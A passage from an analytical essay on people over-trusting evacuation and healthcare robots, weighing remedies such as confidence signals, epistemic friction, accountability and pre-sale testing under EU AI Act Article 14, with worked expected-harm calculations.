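A remedy for deference therefore has to be judged by its effect on good directions as well as bad ones. Suppose that a robot is wrong with probability *p*, and that a remedy reduces the share of people who follow wrong directions by *w* and the share who follow right ones by *r*. In the earlier example of the smoky corridor, a wrong door cost 50, a right one cost 1, and walking back cost 6. Ignoring a wrong direction therefore saves 44, and ignoring a right one costs 5. The remedy does more good than harm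 if

44*pw* > 5(1 − *p*)*r*.

If the robot is wrong one time in 20, *w* has to be at least 2.2 times *r*. If a crush at the entrance raises the harm from walking back to 30, ignoring a wrong direction reduces harm by only 20, while ignoring a right one increases it by 29. In that case, *w* has to be about 28 times *r*. A warning that made people equally suspicious of all directions would do net harm in both cases.

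Laux and Ruschemeier worry that Article 14 encourages this kind of overcorrection. A provider that has to guard against too much trust may design its system to make overseers doubt even correct output. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted more human errors to keep humans in charge of decisions. That choice is easier to defend for court decisions than for fire evacuations, where people mainly want to get out.

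### Stating confidence

A robot that reports its confidence level could reduce both kinds of mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found automation bias tends to be stronger when users get no feedback about the machine's confidence in each case. It also tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action instead of helping people analyze the situation. A guide robot might therefore do better to report smoke on the north stairs than to say only "follow me."

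The smoky corridor shows how much a good confidence signal could be worth. Suppose that a robot is wrong 10% of the time. It reports being unsure in 20% of cases, and those cases include 80% of its errors. It is then wrong 40% of the time when unsure but only 2.5% of the time when sure. Always following it gives an expected harm of 5.9, and always walking back gives 6. Following it only when it is sure gives

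0.8 × (1 + 49 × 0.025) + 0.2 × 6 ≈ 3.0,

about half the harm of either fixed rule.

This works only if the machine can detect which cases are difficult for it. In Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, a sign of difficulty, but it didn't alert the operator. A robot with an outdated floor plan might assign high confidence to every wrong turn. People also have to understand the signal and act on it, and none of the evacuation experiments tested whether they would.

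### Visible faults and less human-like robots

Letting people see that a robot is faulty is an unreliable remedy. Poor guidance deterred most people from following the robot in Georgia Tech's virtual office but nobody in the main experiment in the real hallway, and 59% of people at Merced followed a robot that had twice lost its way and admitted it. In the healthcare study, nearly half of those who suspected a fault in the robot still took its advice. A visible fault can also be a poor guide to whether the next direction is wrong, since a robot that takes a slow route to a meeting room may still lead people correctly to a fire exit.

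People have less to interpret when a robot stops giving directions. When the Merced robot announced an emergency and powered down, everyone found safety. Article 14's stop button could have the same effect if an overseer noticed the fault in time, and a robot that detected its own fault could stop by itself. But the exits in the Merced building were easy to find. In a less familiar building, a robot that shut down whenever it detected even a slight chance of error would deprive people of directions that were usually right.

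The evidence for making robots less human-like is also mixed. The humanoid at Merced persuaded more people to walk into danger than the plainer machine did, but in Scott-Sharoni's experiments a robotic voice was more persuasive than a human-like one. In the healthcare study, 74% of those choosing between the two times followed the sociable robot, compared with 62% for the less sociable one, a difference that was not significant. In the experiment by Manor and colleagues, a robot dog with no face or voice kept students' trust by following them around and responding to what they found. The result suggests that avoiding this effect may require changing how a robot behaves as well as how it looks and sounds.

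### Friction and accountability

Jovchevski and colleagues propose deliberately slowing people down, which they call epistemic friction. One tool is a Reflection Machine, a program that questions the user. A doctor about to accept a computer's diagnosis might have to say what else could explain the symptoms, or which facts about the patient the computer may have overlooked.

The other tool is a defeater, a message that gives the user a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, for example by pointing out that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that fit another disease better. The more transparent healthcare robot came close to giving an undercutting defeater when it revealed where its schedule came from, which may be why more people suspected that someone had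 changed the schedule.

Jovchevski and colleagues favor countering strong automation bias with rebutting defeaters, meaning evidence that a belief is false. But people who show this bias have already considered contrary evidence, so more of it may not change their minds. It might if the evidence came from the machine, since they trust the machine more than their own judgment. A trial could test this by giving all participants the same evidence and telling only half of them that it came from the machine.

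Their case for both tools rests mainly on argument. They cite research suggesting that prompts for reflection can create opportunities to reduce the bias, but they describe no trial in which either tool made people follow fewer wrong recommendations. They also acknowledge that users may answer the questions mechanically or ignore defeaters that appear too often.

Friction also takes time. A healthcare robot could reasonably ask its user to check the label on the medicine before changing the schedule. An evacuation robot couldn't hold a discussion in a smoky corridor, where a long explanation may delay people by several seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks without severe time pressure, and suggest that military teams could reflect during planning.

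Accountability has more experimental support. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Skitka's group in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. Making them accountable only for the joystick task didn't help. But formal accountability had no significant effect on the pilots in the 1998 study, so the remedy may not carry over to professionals. It also applies only to people with an assigned job, such as overseers, so it can't protect a visitor to the building.

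### Testing a robot on people before its sale

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people use AI. They suggest the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the expense. Testing would be more affordable for a robot sold in large numbers, because one set of tests could cover every copy used in a similar setting.

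Suppose that a maker wants to show that fewer than 5% of people would follow its robot in a direction that is plainly wrong. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that none of 59 people would follow it is

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%.

A robot would pass at the usual 95% confidence level if all 59 people in the test refused to follow it toward danger. At Merced, about half of the people with the less human-like robot followed it toward danger, so that robot would almost certainly fail. The maker would also have to test good directions on a second group, since a robot that nobody followed would pass the first test.
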